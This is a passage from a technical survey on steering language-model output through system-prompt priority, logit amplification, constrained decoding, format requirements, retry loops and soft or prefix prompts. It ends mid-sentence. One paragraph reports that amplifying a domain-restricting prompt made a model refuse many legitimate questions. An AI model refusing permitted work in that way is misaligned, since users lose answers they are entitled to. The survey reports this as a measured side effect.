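OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives the developer's system prompt priority over a user's request when the two conflict. For example, a travel company may need short answers that fit on its page even when a customer asks for long ones. Models have to learn this priority in training because attention processes the system prompt and the user's message in the same way.

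In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless contradictions. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. The other conflicts concerned language, capital letters, word counts and the use of certain words. The researchers combined six pairs of rules with 100 tasks and tried each pair both ways round, which made 1,200 prompts. They scored the answers with a program. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the system prompt's rule. The first column is a baseline, with a single rule and no conflict.

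| Model | No conflict | Conflict | "You must always follow this constraint" | Rules labelled and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 |

Each rule in a pair appeared in the system prompt half the time, so a model that always followed the same rule, regardless of priority, would score 50%. In the plain version of the conflict, all six models scored below that. They either favoured the user's rule or gave an answer that satisfied neither, for example by mixing French and English. Their answers rarely mentioned the contradiction. Llama 70B's did so most often, in 20% of cases.

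A developer who sets a length may mean it only as a default, in which case the user's wish should arguably win. The third column of figures partly removes this ambiguity, because there the system prompt said that the model must always follow the rule. Only GPT-4o then went above 50%, and it fell to 41% with longer, more detailed prompts.

The last column shows that most of the models could prioritize one rule over another when the prompt labelled them "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and said which to follow in a conflict. This worked slightly better when the ranking was in the user's message, so the explicit labels mattered more than the special status of the system prompt. Developers can rarely use this method, because they would have to label a request that the user hasn't yet written.

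All six models also had biases of their own, favouring lowercase over capitals and ten or more sentences over fewer than five. When one rule required the words "awesome" and "need" and the other forbade them, the models tended to leave them out. This is further evidence that naming a word doesn't usually make a model use it, although most texts wouldn't contain "awesome" anyway.

All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 perform. Researchers still use the test, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) includes conflicts from it among its benchmarks. Newer models do better on system prompts in general. Kutomanov reports that GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the dialogues in AdvancedIF, a test written by experts in which one of three parts covers system prompts. That figure averages all three parts and doesn't isolate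 conflicts, so it can't be compared with those in the table.

### Turning up the system prompt

When a system prompt moves the model in the right direction but not far enough, software can amplify its effect during decoding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, call their version of this system prompt strength. At every token, the model computes its logits twice, once with the developer's prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The user's message and the answer so far are the same both times. The software then draws the next token from

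softmax(z_target + α (z_target − z_default))

where z_target and z_default are the two sets of logits and α is the strength. At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding with the developer's prompt. Higher values favour the tokens that this prompt made likelier than the default did.

Suppose the constellation list has reached Andromeda, which the astronomer Ptolemy catalogued in the second century but did not invent. The developer's rule about writing "unknown", now in the system prompt, raises that word's logit from 1 to 2 and lowers the logit of "Ptolemy" from 4 to 3, but the most likely answer stays the same. The last three columns give the resulting probabilities, assuming only three candidates.

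| Next token | Default logit | Target logit | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 4 | 3 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.047 |
| unknown | 1 | 2 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.936 |
| Hevelius | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

At α = 1, the difference of +1 for "unknown" raises its logit to 3, while "Ptolemy" falls to 2, so "unknown" now ranks above "Ptolemy". But the method amplifies the prompt's effect whether or not the resulting answer is correct. If the prompt also makes "unknown" slightly more likely for constellations that Johannes Hevelius did introduce, a high α can make those entries wrong.

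Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The method helped most where the prompt went against the model's training as a capable, helpful assistant. Told to act as a student who is weak at mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B still solved 91% of school problems. It solved 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. But its score as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2, so some of what looked like acting was a general loss of ability.

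Amplification helped less with ordinary formatting rules. On IFEval, α = 1 raised accuracy by 8.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by one to three points for the other four models. The mean gain in the results table is about three points, although the paper's text gives 5.2. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. But amplification made accuracy depend less on the prompt's wording. Across five phrasings of the same rules, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B ranged from 57% to 64% without amplification and from 65% to 69% at α = 1.

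In another test, similar to the conflicts that Geng and colleagues studied, the system prompt restricted the model to one field, such as medicine, and users asked about something else. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18% of these off-topic questions without amplification and 61% at α = 1. But amplification also made the model refuse more legitimate questions. The share it accepted fell from 99% to 73% at α = 1 and to 44% at α = 2.

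A more specific contrast avoided most of this damage. Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. With this contrast and α = 3, the same model refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. However, Qwen2.5 7B, which had initially refused too many legitimate questions, accepted more of them but also refused fewer off-topic ones.

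The method takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary decoding and needs access to the full logits, which companies selling access to closed models don't normally provide. It also depends on the prompt having shifted the model's probabilities in the intended direction. In the minority of Rana's cases where a ban made the forbidden word more likely, amplifying the difference between the two prompts would make that word even more likely.

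## Rules enforced while the text is being written

Amplifying a system prompt works only if the prompt already has some effect. Constrained decoding can enforce a rule even when the prompt has no effect, because before each token is sampled, a program removes every token that would break the rule.

### From a rule to a mask

Developers write the rule as a regular expression, which is a pattern for text, or as a JSON schema, which lists the fields a JSON text must have and the kind of value each may hold. Software compiles simple rules into a finite automaton, a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each state and character. The text may end in some of these states, called accepting states.

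This example uses one entry of the constellation list and a schema with a single field, "by", whose value is one or more letters. If the schema allows no spaces, every valid text looks like `{"by":"Hevelius"}`. The automaton reads characters, but a token may cover several characters. The whole vocabulary in this example is `{`, `{"`, `"`, `:`, `":"`, `",`, `"}`, `}`, `by`, `Sure`, `Hevelius`, `unknown` and a marker that ends the text. The table traces one run.

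| Text so far | Next character must be | Allowed tokens | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` | `{` `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `b` | `by` | `by` |
| `{"by` | `"` | `"` `":"` | `":"` |
| `{"by":"` | a letter | `by` `Sure` `Hevelius` `unknown` | `Hevelius` |
| `{"by":"Hevelius` | a letter or `"` | `by` `Sure` `Hevelius` `unknown` `"` `"}` | `"}` |
| `{"by":"Hevelius"}` | none | end marker | end marker |

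The token `":"` straddles a boundary, because it closes the field's name, adds the colon and opens the value. To test such a token, the program has to run all of its characters through the automaton. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the exact condition:

allowed(q) = { w : δ*(q, w) is live }

Here q is the current state, δ*(q, w) is the state the automaton reaches after reading all of token w, and a state is live if some path leads from it to an accepting state. In the fifth row, `",` fails this test because, although its quotation mark is allowed, this schema has no second field for the comma to introduce.

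The program then sets all other logits to minus infinity. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to `Sure`, 0.2 to `{` and 0.1 to `{"`, masking leaves `{` with two thirds and `{"` with one third. After the program draws a token, the automaton moves to its new state and the cycle repeats. `Sure` becomes legal again in the fourth row, because inside a string it is ordinary text.

Testing every token at every step is slow, since a model like GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) avoided this by listing the allowed tokens for each state before the model starts writing, so the program only has to look up the list for the current state. Their method became the basis of Outlines, an open-source library.

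JSON allows lists and objects to be nested to any depth, so a finite automaton can't handle all of it, because it has no way to remember how many brackets are open. Engines for such formats use a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to one another, and a stack that records which rules are unfinished. The stack can grow without limit, so no table can list the valid tokens for every possible stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) found that the top of the stack nearly always determines whether a token is valid. The exceptions are tokens that finish one element and continue into the enclosing one. For example, `"]` is valid only if the string it closes is part of a list. With the JSON grammar and the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1, there were 1,134 such tokens, and further analysis of the grammar reduced them to 120. XGrammar checks these while the text is being written and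 looks up the rest in a table.

Constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary decoding, because when the rule permits only one continuation, an engine can write it without running the model. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured 6 to 9 milliseconds per token for Guidance, an engine that does this, and 15 to 17 for the same model with no engine. Another engine, Outlines, took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, after several seconds of preparation for each schema.

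### What the program guarantees

If the engine implements the rule correctly and the model finishes the text, the text has the required form. Until then, the engine guarantees only that the text so far is the beginning of some valid text. Willard and Louf's procedure stops at the length limit even if the model hasn't finished, and a constellation list that breaks off after 60 entries won't parse. If the schema sets no maximum number of entries, the model can also repeat one valid entry until it reaches the limit.

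Real engines often fail to meet even this conditional guarantee. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from working software, and tested six engines on them. The table gives results for two groups of schemas from GitHub, one with 10 to 30 fields per schema and the other with 100 to 500. Each figure is a percentage of all schemas in the group.

| Engine | 10–30 fields: accepted | 10–30 fields: valid output | 100–500 fields: accepted | 100–500 fields: valid output |
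|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 | – | 13 |
| Guidance | 90 | 86 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 85 | 75 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 91 | 79 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 86 | 59 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 29 | 9 | 9 |

The open engines ran a model of one billion parameters and had one attempt per schema, with 40 seconds to prepare and 40 to write. OpenAI's engine ran a different model, so its figures aren't directly comparable. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. In an official test suite covering 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid text in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. OpenAI's engine refused most schemas but was reliable on those it accepted. A developer can see a refusal but not that an engine has silently ignored part of a schema, so it is worth validating the finished text even when an engine has enforced the schema.

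These figures date from January 2025, and engines have developed since. *XGrammar-2* (2026), for example, is a version of XGrammar for agents. But large schemas were still a problem a year later. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of which supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. None produced any valid output with a 369-field schema for company filings.

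An enforced rule can also block something the developer wanted. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an agent system that required JSON answers and let models call tools. The mask blocked the tokens that begin a tool call, so the models stopped using tools, although every answer still obeyed the schema.

Masking can guarantee the structure of the output, but not that its content is correct. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that masking left a gap in meaning that varied with model size. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the worrying case for models with fewer than three billion parameters as "wrong answer, valid schema".

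### Banning a word

A mask can enforce the kind of ban that models break most often, where the forbidden word is the obvious answer. But blocking one token isn't enough, because a word can usually be split into tokens in several ways. If a program blocks only the token "Paris", the model can still write "Par" followed by "is". The program therefore has to track the letters with an automaton and block any token that would complete the word. It also has to check where words begin and end, or a ban on "paris" will rule out "comparison".

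Even then, the ban takes effect only after the model has written part of the word. Once it has written "Par" on its way to "Paris", the program rules out "is", and the model has to continue from a beginning it might not otherwise have chosen, perhaps with "Parma". Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, object to masking because it can force a model into highly improbable tokens. The ban also covers only the spelling, so the model can still write "the French capital".

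Building a word from an unusual sequence of tokens can affect the text that follows. In an example from *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024), a model must match a pattern that isn't mentioned in its context. It starts with the most likely token that fits, "r", and ends up writing "racecar" as "r", "a", "ce" and "car". The letters are correct, but the model's later calculations depend on the tokens, and this sequence may have been rare in its training data.

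### How masking distorts the choice

The late ban on "Paris" is an example of a general problem. A mask checks whether a valid continuation exists, but not how likely the model is to write it.

Suppose the "by" field now allows spaces but accepts only two values, "Petrus Plancius" and "Johannes Hevelius", and the list has reached Tucana. Plancius introduced this constellation in the late sixteenth century, and Johann Bayer's star atlas of 1603 made it widely known. The model gives "Johann" a probability of 0.9 and would nearly always continue with "Bayer", which the field doesn't accept. It would add "es Hevelius" only 1% of the time. It gives "Petrus" a probability of 0.1 and would follow it with "Plancius" 90% of the time. The mask has to allow "Johann" because a permitted name begins with it.

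| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid continuation | Product | Share of valid texts | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johann | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| Petrus | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 90.9% | 10% |

When the model writes without masking, ten out of eleven valid texts name Plancius. With masking, nine out of ten name Hevelius, because once the model has written "Johann", the program removes "Bayer" and leaves only "Hevelius". Greedy decoding with masking would name Hevelius every time.

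To sample valid texts in the model's own proportions, a program would have to draw each token w from

Q(w) ∝ P(w) · c(w)

where P(w) is the model's probability for the token and c(w) is the chance that the model, continuing freely after it, would produce a valid text. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call c the expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 wherever it is above zero. The exact value is impractical to compute, because it depends on every possible continuation.

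Park and colleagues showed the effect on a real model. When they asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then enforced a grammar that allows any five-digit binary string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the model began with 0 about half the time and the mask then forced it to complete 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that gives every string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

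Their correction, called ASAp, learns from repeated samples. It starts like ordinary masking, with c = 1 for every token that could lead to a valid text. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and subtracts the probability that the mask removed at each step. In the Tucana example, one sample that starts with "Johann" shows that 99% of the probability after it was invalid, so c for "Johann" drops to 0.01. The weights for the next sample are 0.009 for "Johann" and 0.1 for "Petrus", which cuts the share of "Johann" from 90% to about 8%. A sample that starts with "Petrus" then lowers c for "Petrus" to 0.9, and the shares become exact.

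Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp can take a long time to explore them. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, mostly small programming tasks. On one problem where the correction worked quickly, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 from plain masking. On another, ASAp was still far from the right proportions after 2,000 samples and gave only 69 correct answers, compared with 363 from plain masking. ASAp's first sample is never better than one from plain masking, so the method is of little use to someone who needs a single answer.

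Melcer and colleagues compare methods by how far each goes back after reaching an invalid token. Plain masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning. Their own method, *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, goes back a random distance, most often to a recent point where the model gave several tokens similar probabilities. This takes less computation than starting again and distorts less than masking, but it still only approximates the model's relative probabilities for valid texts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that starts from one sample, then repeatedly proposes a changed version and accepts or rejects it at random according to its probability. Each proposal requires more computation from the model.

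### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Will Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, the company behind Outlines. Geng and colleagues summarize his argument as attributing the losses to poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. They repeated three of the reasoning tasks with his prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model did at least as well with each of the four engines as without one, and it gained about three points on each task with Guidance. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* called Kurt's case limited because it rested on a single model, and tested GPT-4o mini as well.

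The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A strict format involves both a request in the prompt and a mask during decoding, and either could do harm. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two by running the same prompts with and without the mask. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on science, mathematics and logic questions, using four formats. They counted an answer as correct if its content was right, even if the format was broken.

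| Condition | Valid format (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5 |
| Format requested | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2 | 55.7 |

Requesting a format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. The harm that Tam and colleagues observed was therefore probably real but had less to do with masking than many people assumed. Shorter answers may explain part of it. When a prompt asked for a format, 71% of answers were shorter than their free-form versions, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 fewer tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most.

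Newer closed models showed almost no loss when asked for a format, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average. But enforcing an XML grammar lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points, compared with under three when the prompt only asked for XML. With the grammar enforced, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. It didn't have this problem with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered only JSON.

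Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a mask can't do harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof rests on a short formula. For a valid text y,

P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t. No Z is greater than 1, so masking can only raise the probability of a valid text. If the right answer is valid, its probability can't fall.

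This is consistent with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, as the Tucana example shows. The mask raises the probability of the right answer, "Petrus Plancius", from 0.09 to 0.10, but it raises the probability of a wrong one, "Johannes Hevelius", from 0.009 to 0.90. Nearly all of that second increase came from invalid answers, mostly "Johann Bayer", which a program could have rejected. In the proof, unreadable answers and wrong ones count as equally bad, but for a developer who would rather have an error message than a false entry, masking has made things worse.

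The proof also holds the model's reasoning fixed and covers only the answer. In experiments with ten open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or improved accuracy, but unlike Lee and colleagues, they too counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't read it. The largest and most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that used knowledge about the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the program could require exactly four letters. Rules about the reasoning were less dependable. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

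Other recent work also suggests that requiring a format does no general harm. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues) used causal inference to separate the effect of format from other influences. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), such an analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The choice of format can still matter a great deal in a particular task. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues) tested 13 open models on extracting names and other details from text, and changing only the requested format shifted scores by 2 to 46 points out of 100. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro) found similarly large shifts in fine-tuned models, and no format that was always best. Developers therefore have to test formats on their own task.

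### Why reasoning first helps

A schema that puts the answer first makes the model answer before it has written out any reasoning. Each token gets a fixed amount of computation, so a problem with many steps needs many tokens. Lee and colleagues cite CRANE, a 2025 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, for a proof that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning, can solve only a narrow class of problems. CRANE addresses this by adding grammar rules that let the model reason freely before it answers.

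When the model reasons freely first, the mask also distorts its probabilities less. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability of the allowed tokens. In the JSON example, α was only 0.3, so the distortion was 1.2. If the model writes a draft before the JSON, α may rise to 0.95, and the distortion falls to 0.05. The grammar and the model's weights are unchanged, but the model now computes its probabilities from text that includes the draft.

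The simplest arrangement is a schema that puts a "reason" field before the "answer" field, though models often reason less well inside JSON than in plain text. In the last-letters task, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got 45% right with a reason field and 66% when it reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer under a mask. The larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the reason field, 78% to 72%.

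Lee and colleagues tested two ways of separating the steps. Answering freely and then reformatting the answer in a second request raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average and significantly lowered it in only 2 of 72 comparisons, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think before writing a single formatted answer raised accuracy by 9.2 points but lowered it in 11 comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues used a method that needs only one request and added fewer than 15 tokens. The model writes freely until it produces the token that would end its answer. The program then switches the mask on, and the model writes the JSON.

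### Values the schema forces

A schema also limits which answers are possible. Suppose nobody knows who introduced a certain constellation, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "Petrus Plancius" 0.06 and "Johannes Hevelius" 0.04. If the schema lists only the two names, the mask removes "unknown" and rescales the rest, so the file will contain Plancius 60% of the time and Hevelius 40%. The file doesn't show that the model gave a probability of 0.90 to an answer the schema excluded.

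Willard and Louf's paper contains such a case. Asked when Noam Chomsky was born, GPT-2 wrote without restrictions that it was "about 1895", near Paris. When the program then restricted the answer to a four-digit year beginning with 19, the output was 1952. Both answers are wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928, but the second looks like an ordinary database entry.

Some tests reward forced values. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, answered 22.9% of four-choice science questions correctly in free text, which is worse than random guessing. With masked JSON it scored about five points higher. They attribute the gain to the mask, which limited the model to valid options without improving its reasoning. On a test that gives no credit for leaving a question open, this gain looks like progress. Checking that an output fits its schema can't detect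 the problem either, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also scores the values.

The developer can easily fix this by adding "unknown" to the permitted names, or by allowing null, JSON's empty value, in a field that otherwise takes only numbers. The model can then abstain, though it may still choose a name.

### Checking the finished text and trying again

A developer can also let the model write freely, check the result and ask again if it fails. This works with closed models whose logits aren't available, and the check can cover things that a mask can't easily handle, such as whether code runs. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

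| Pass rate p | Average attempts | Attempts for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 |

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It avoids the distortion caused by masking because the texts that pass keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. In the Tucana example, p is 0.099, so it takes about ten attempts to get a valid name, and that name is Plancius 91% of the time. Masking takes one attempt but produces Plancius only 10% of the time.

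The method becomes useless as p approaches zero. For example, Gemini wrote only three perfect essays out of 160 with Eliav's 80 rules, or about one success per 53 attempts. Park and colleagues rule out the method for long texts under restrictive grammars, where almost every free attempt is invalid.

An average pass rate can also hide prompts that almost always fail. If half of a developer's prompts pass 99% of the time and the other half 1%, the overall rate is 50%, but the average prompt needs about 50 attempts, not the two that the overall rate suggests. Nearly all of those attempts are for the harder half. Retrying also needs some randomness, since greedy decoding would produce the same failed text again. A sensible program therefore limits the number of attempts and reports an error when it reaches the limit.

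Masking and checking work well together. The program can enforce the JSON format during decoding, then compare each name with a reference list and ask the model again only for the entries that fail. But repeated attempts give a faulty checker more chances to accept a bad answer. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of these and rejects 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so about 31% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

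## Learned soft prompts and the limits of what a prompt can change

Enforced rules leave the content of an answer to the model, and a developer who dislikes that content has to reword the request. A soft prompt offers another way to change it, because training can adjust the prompt's vectors directly instead of searching for better words.

### Training the prompt instead of the model

Most later work builds on two papers from 2021. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant described prompt tuning, in which the learned vectors enter once, just past the embedding table and ahead of the user's text. The training data are pairs of a request x and a desired answer y. Training looks for the vectors s_1 to s_m that make the desired answers as probable as possible:

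minimize over s_1, …, s_m:  −Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log P(y_t | s_1, …, s_m, x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the t-th token of the desired answer. At each step the software runs the model, works backwards through every layer to find how a small change to each number in the vectors would affect the total, and then changes only the vectors. Training therefore requires nearly the same process as fine-tuning but adjusts far fewer numbers. An embedding in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so twenty vectors of that length contain 81,920. The model has about 6.7 billion weights, roughly 82,000 times as many.

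Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, added learned vectors at every attention layer instead of only at the input. *The Role of Output Vocabulary in T2T LMs for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2023), which uses the method to translate questions into database queries, writes the change to a layer's keys K and values V as

K′ = [h_K ; K],  V′ = [h_V ; V]

where h_K and h_V are the learned keys and values placed in front of the real ones. With 20 positions and 32 layers, a model the size of Llama 2 7B would have 5.2 million adjustable values, still less than 0.1% of its weights.

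A soft prompt can do everything a written prompt can, because the embeddings of the written words are one possible choice of vectors, and a prefix can do everything a soft prompt can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a soft prompt can produce more continuations than a written prompt of the same length. When they gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as the whole prompt, it produced 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively.

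Since the weights don't change, one copy of a model can serve many tasks, with a different set of vectors for each. Removing the vectors restores the original behaviour. Li and Liang also found that prefix tuning did better than fine-tuning on kinds of data not seen in training, though they couldn't explain why.

### Distilling an instruction into a vector

Prompt tuning normally needs examples with correct answers. A developer who already has a written instruction that works can use the model's own output instead. The software runs the model twice on each request, once with the instruction I and once with a learned vector s in its place, and adjusts s until the two runs give the same probabilities for the next token:

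minimize over s:  Σ_x Σ_t KL( P(· | I, x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) ‖ P(· | s, x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The model itself can generate the answers y with the written instruction in its prompt. Some researchers call this kind of vector a steering token.

In the earlier example about Andromeda, the rule about writing "unknown" raised that word's probability from 0.05 to 0.26 and lowered that of "Ptolemy" from 0.94 to 0.71. The divergence between these distributions is 0.27, and distillation would bring it towards zero. Even with a perfect copy of the instruction, the model would still answer "Ptolemy" 71% of the time, because distillation reproduces the instruction's effects, including its failures. Ordinary prompt tuning on examples where the answer is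 "unknown" would instead keep raising that word's probability towards one. Distillation saves space, since one vector can replace a paragraph of text in every request, but we can't expect it to make the model follow the rule more often than the instruction did.

### What a soft prompt demands from a developer

Both kinds of training require backpropagating through the model and giving it input vectors that match no token. Companies that sell access to closed models usually accept only text, so in practice soft prompts are used with open models or by the companies themselves.

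Soft prompts can also learn shortcuts from their training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes for a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which contain no information about language. The prefixes still scored well above chance, apparently because they had learned which label was most common in the training data. If 80% of a developer's example entries are "unknown", a soft prompt trained on them may learn to favour "unknown" whatever the constellation.

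A soft prompt generally works only with the model it was trained on. Other models often need vectors of a different length, and even when the length matches, they may use the numbers differently. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether soft prompts could transfer between models with some extra work. Until someone shows that they can, switching models means training a new soft prompt, while a written prompt only needs to be tested again.

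The vectors are also unreadable. Interpreting each one as the word with the nearest embedding can be misleading. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi et al., 2021) found soft prompts that worked for a task although their nearest words were about something unrelated. A developer therefore can't check a soft prompt by reading it, or remove one rule from it by deleting a line, and can find out what it does only by testing the model's output.

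LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, learns a small correction to the model's weight matrices. A developer can add this correction to the weights after training, so it takes up no space in a request. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, classified 382 methods and found no way to merge soft prompts or prefixes into the weights under their rewriting rules, although they haven't ruled out every possible merge. The learned vectors therefore take up space in each request. They also can't be set to reproduce the original model exactly, because softmax gives every position some attention.

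### How a prefix changes attention

The effect on a single attention layer follows from the formula for attention. For a given position i, let e_j = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) measure how well its query matches the key at position j, and let Z be the sum of all the e_j. Without a prefix, the attention weight on position j is a_ij = e_j / Z. A prefix vector with key k_0 and value v_0 adds one term, e_0, to the sum:

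a′_ij = e_j / (e_0 + Z) = (1 − α_i) a_ij, where α_i = e_0 / (e_0 + Z)

The share α_i is the attention that now goes to the prefix. The output of the layer, previously y_i, becomes

y′_i = (1 − α_i) y_i + α_i v_0

The prefix therefore shrinks the original output and adds a multiple of v_0, a vector that doesn't depend on the text. Suppose "tomato" gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad", 0.3 to "bowl" and 0.1 to "the". If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "bowl". Petrov and colleagues proved that no prefix can change such ratios within the layer. Fine-tuning can change them because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

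The same algebra applies to written prompts, because their tokens are also extra positions with keys and values. In the first layer, a system prompt can't change the relative attention weights among the user's words.

With several prefix vectors, the layer adds a weighted average of their values. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes this as a small computation that runs beside the attention layer, with α_i as a gate. If the prefix has at least as many vectors as an attention head has dimensions, typically 128, the added vector could point in any direction within that head. But Petrov and colleagues found that with trained prefixes, the split of attention among the prefix positions hardly varied between inputs, so the added vector kept nearly the same direction.

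To test what such an addition can achieve, they trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it got 91% of sequences right. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but using a prefix of one vector instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

Another small model had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model picked one at random and was right about a quarter of the time. Adding a learned prefix vector raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The model already had the skills, so the prefix only had to select one.

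A third model, with 40 layers, had learned the same four tasks. With prefixes of ten vectors, it could sort the digits and then add one to each, a combination of two familiar tasks, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurred. The model was large enough for that task, which a transformer with two layers can solve exactly. These results suggest that a prefix can select and combine what a model has learned but has trouble adding a skill. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial models, because training on much of the internet covers counting, sorting in both directions and most other tasks a developer would think of.

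### Do prefixes change attention patterns or not?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that prefixes are weak because attention patterns stay fixed. They trained a prefix for Llama 2 7B to label emotions in online comments, then mapped the attention in the model's final layer for two texts. After they removed the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining weights, the pattern still differed greatly from the original model's.

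This seems to contradict the proof, but the proof compares the layer with and without a prefix on the same input. That condition holds in the first layer. The second layer receives the outputs of the first, which the prefix has already changed. Leaving out the other parts of the network, suppose every position gives the prefix the same share α. The second layer's score for a pair of positions i and j is then

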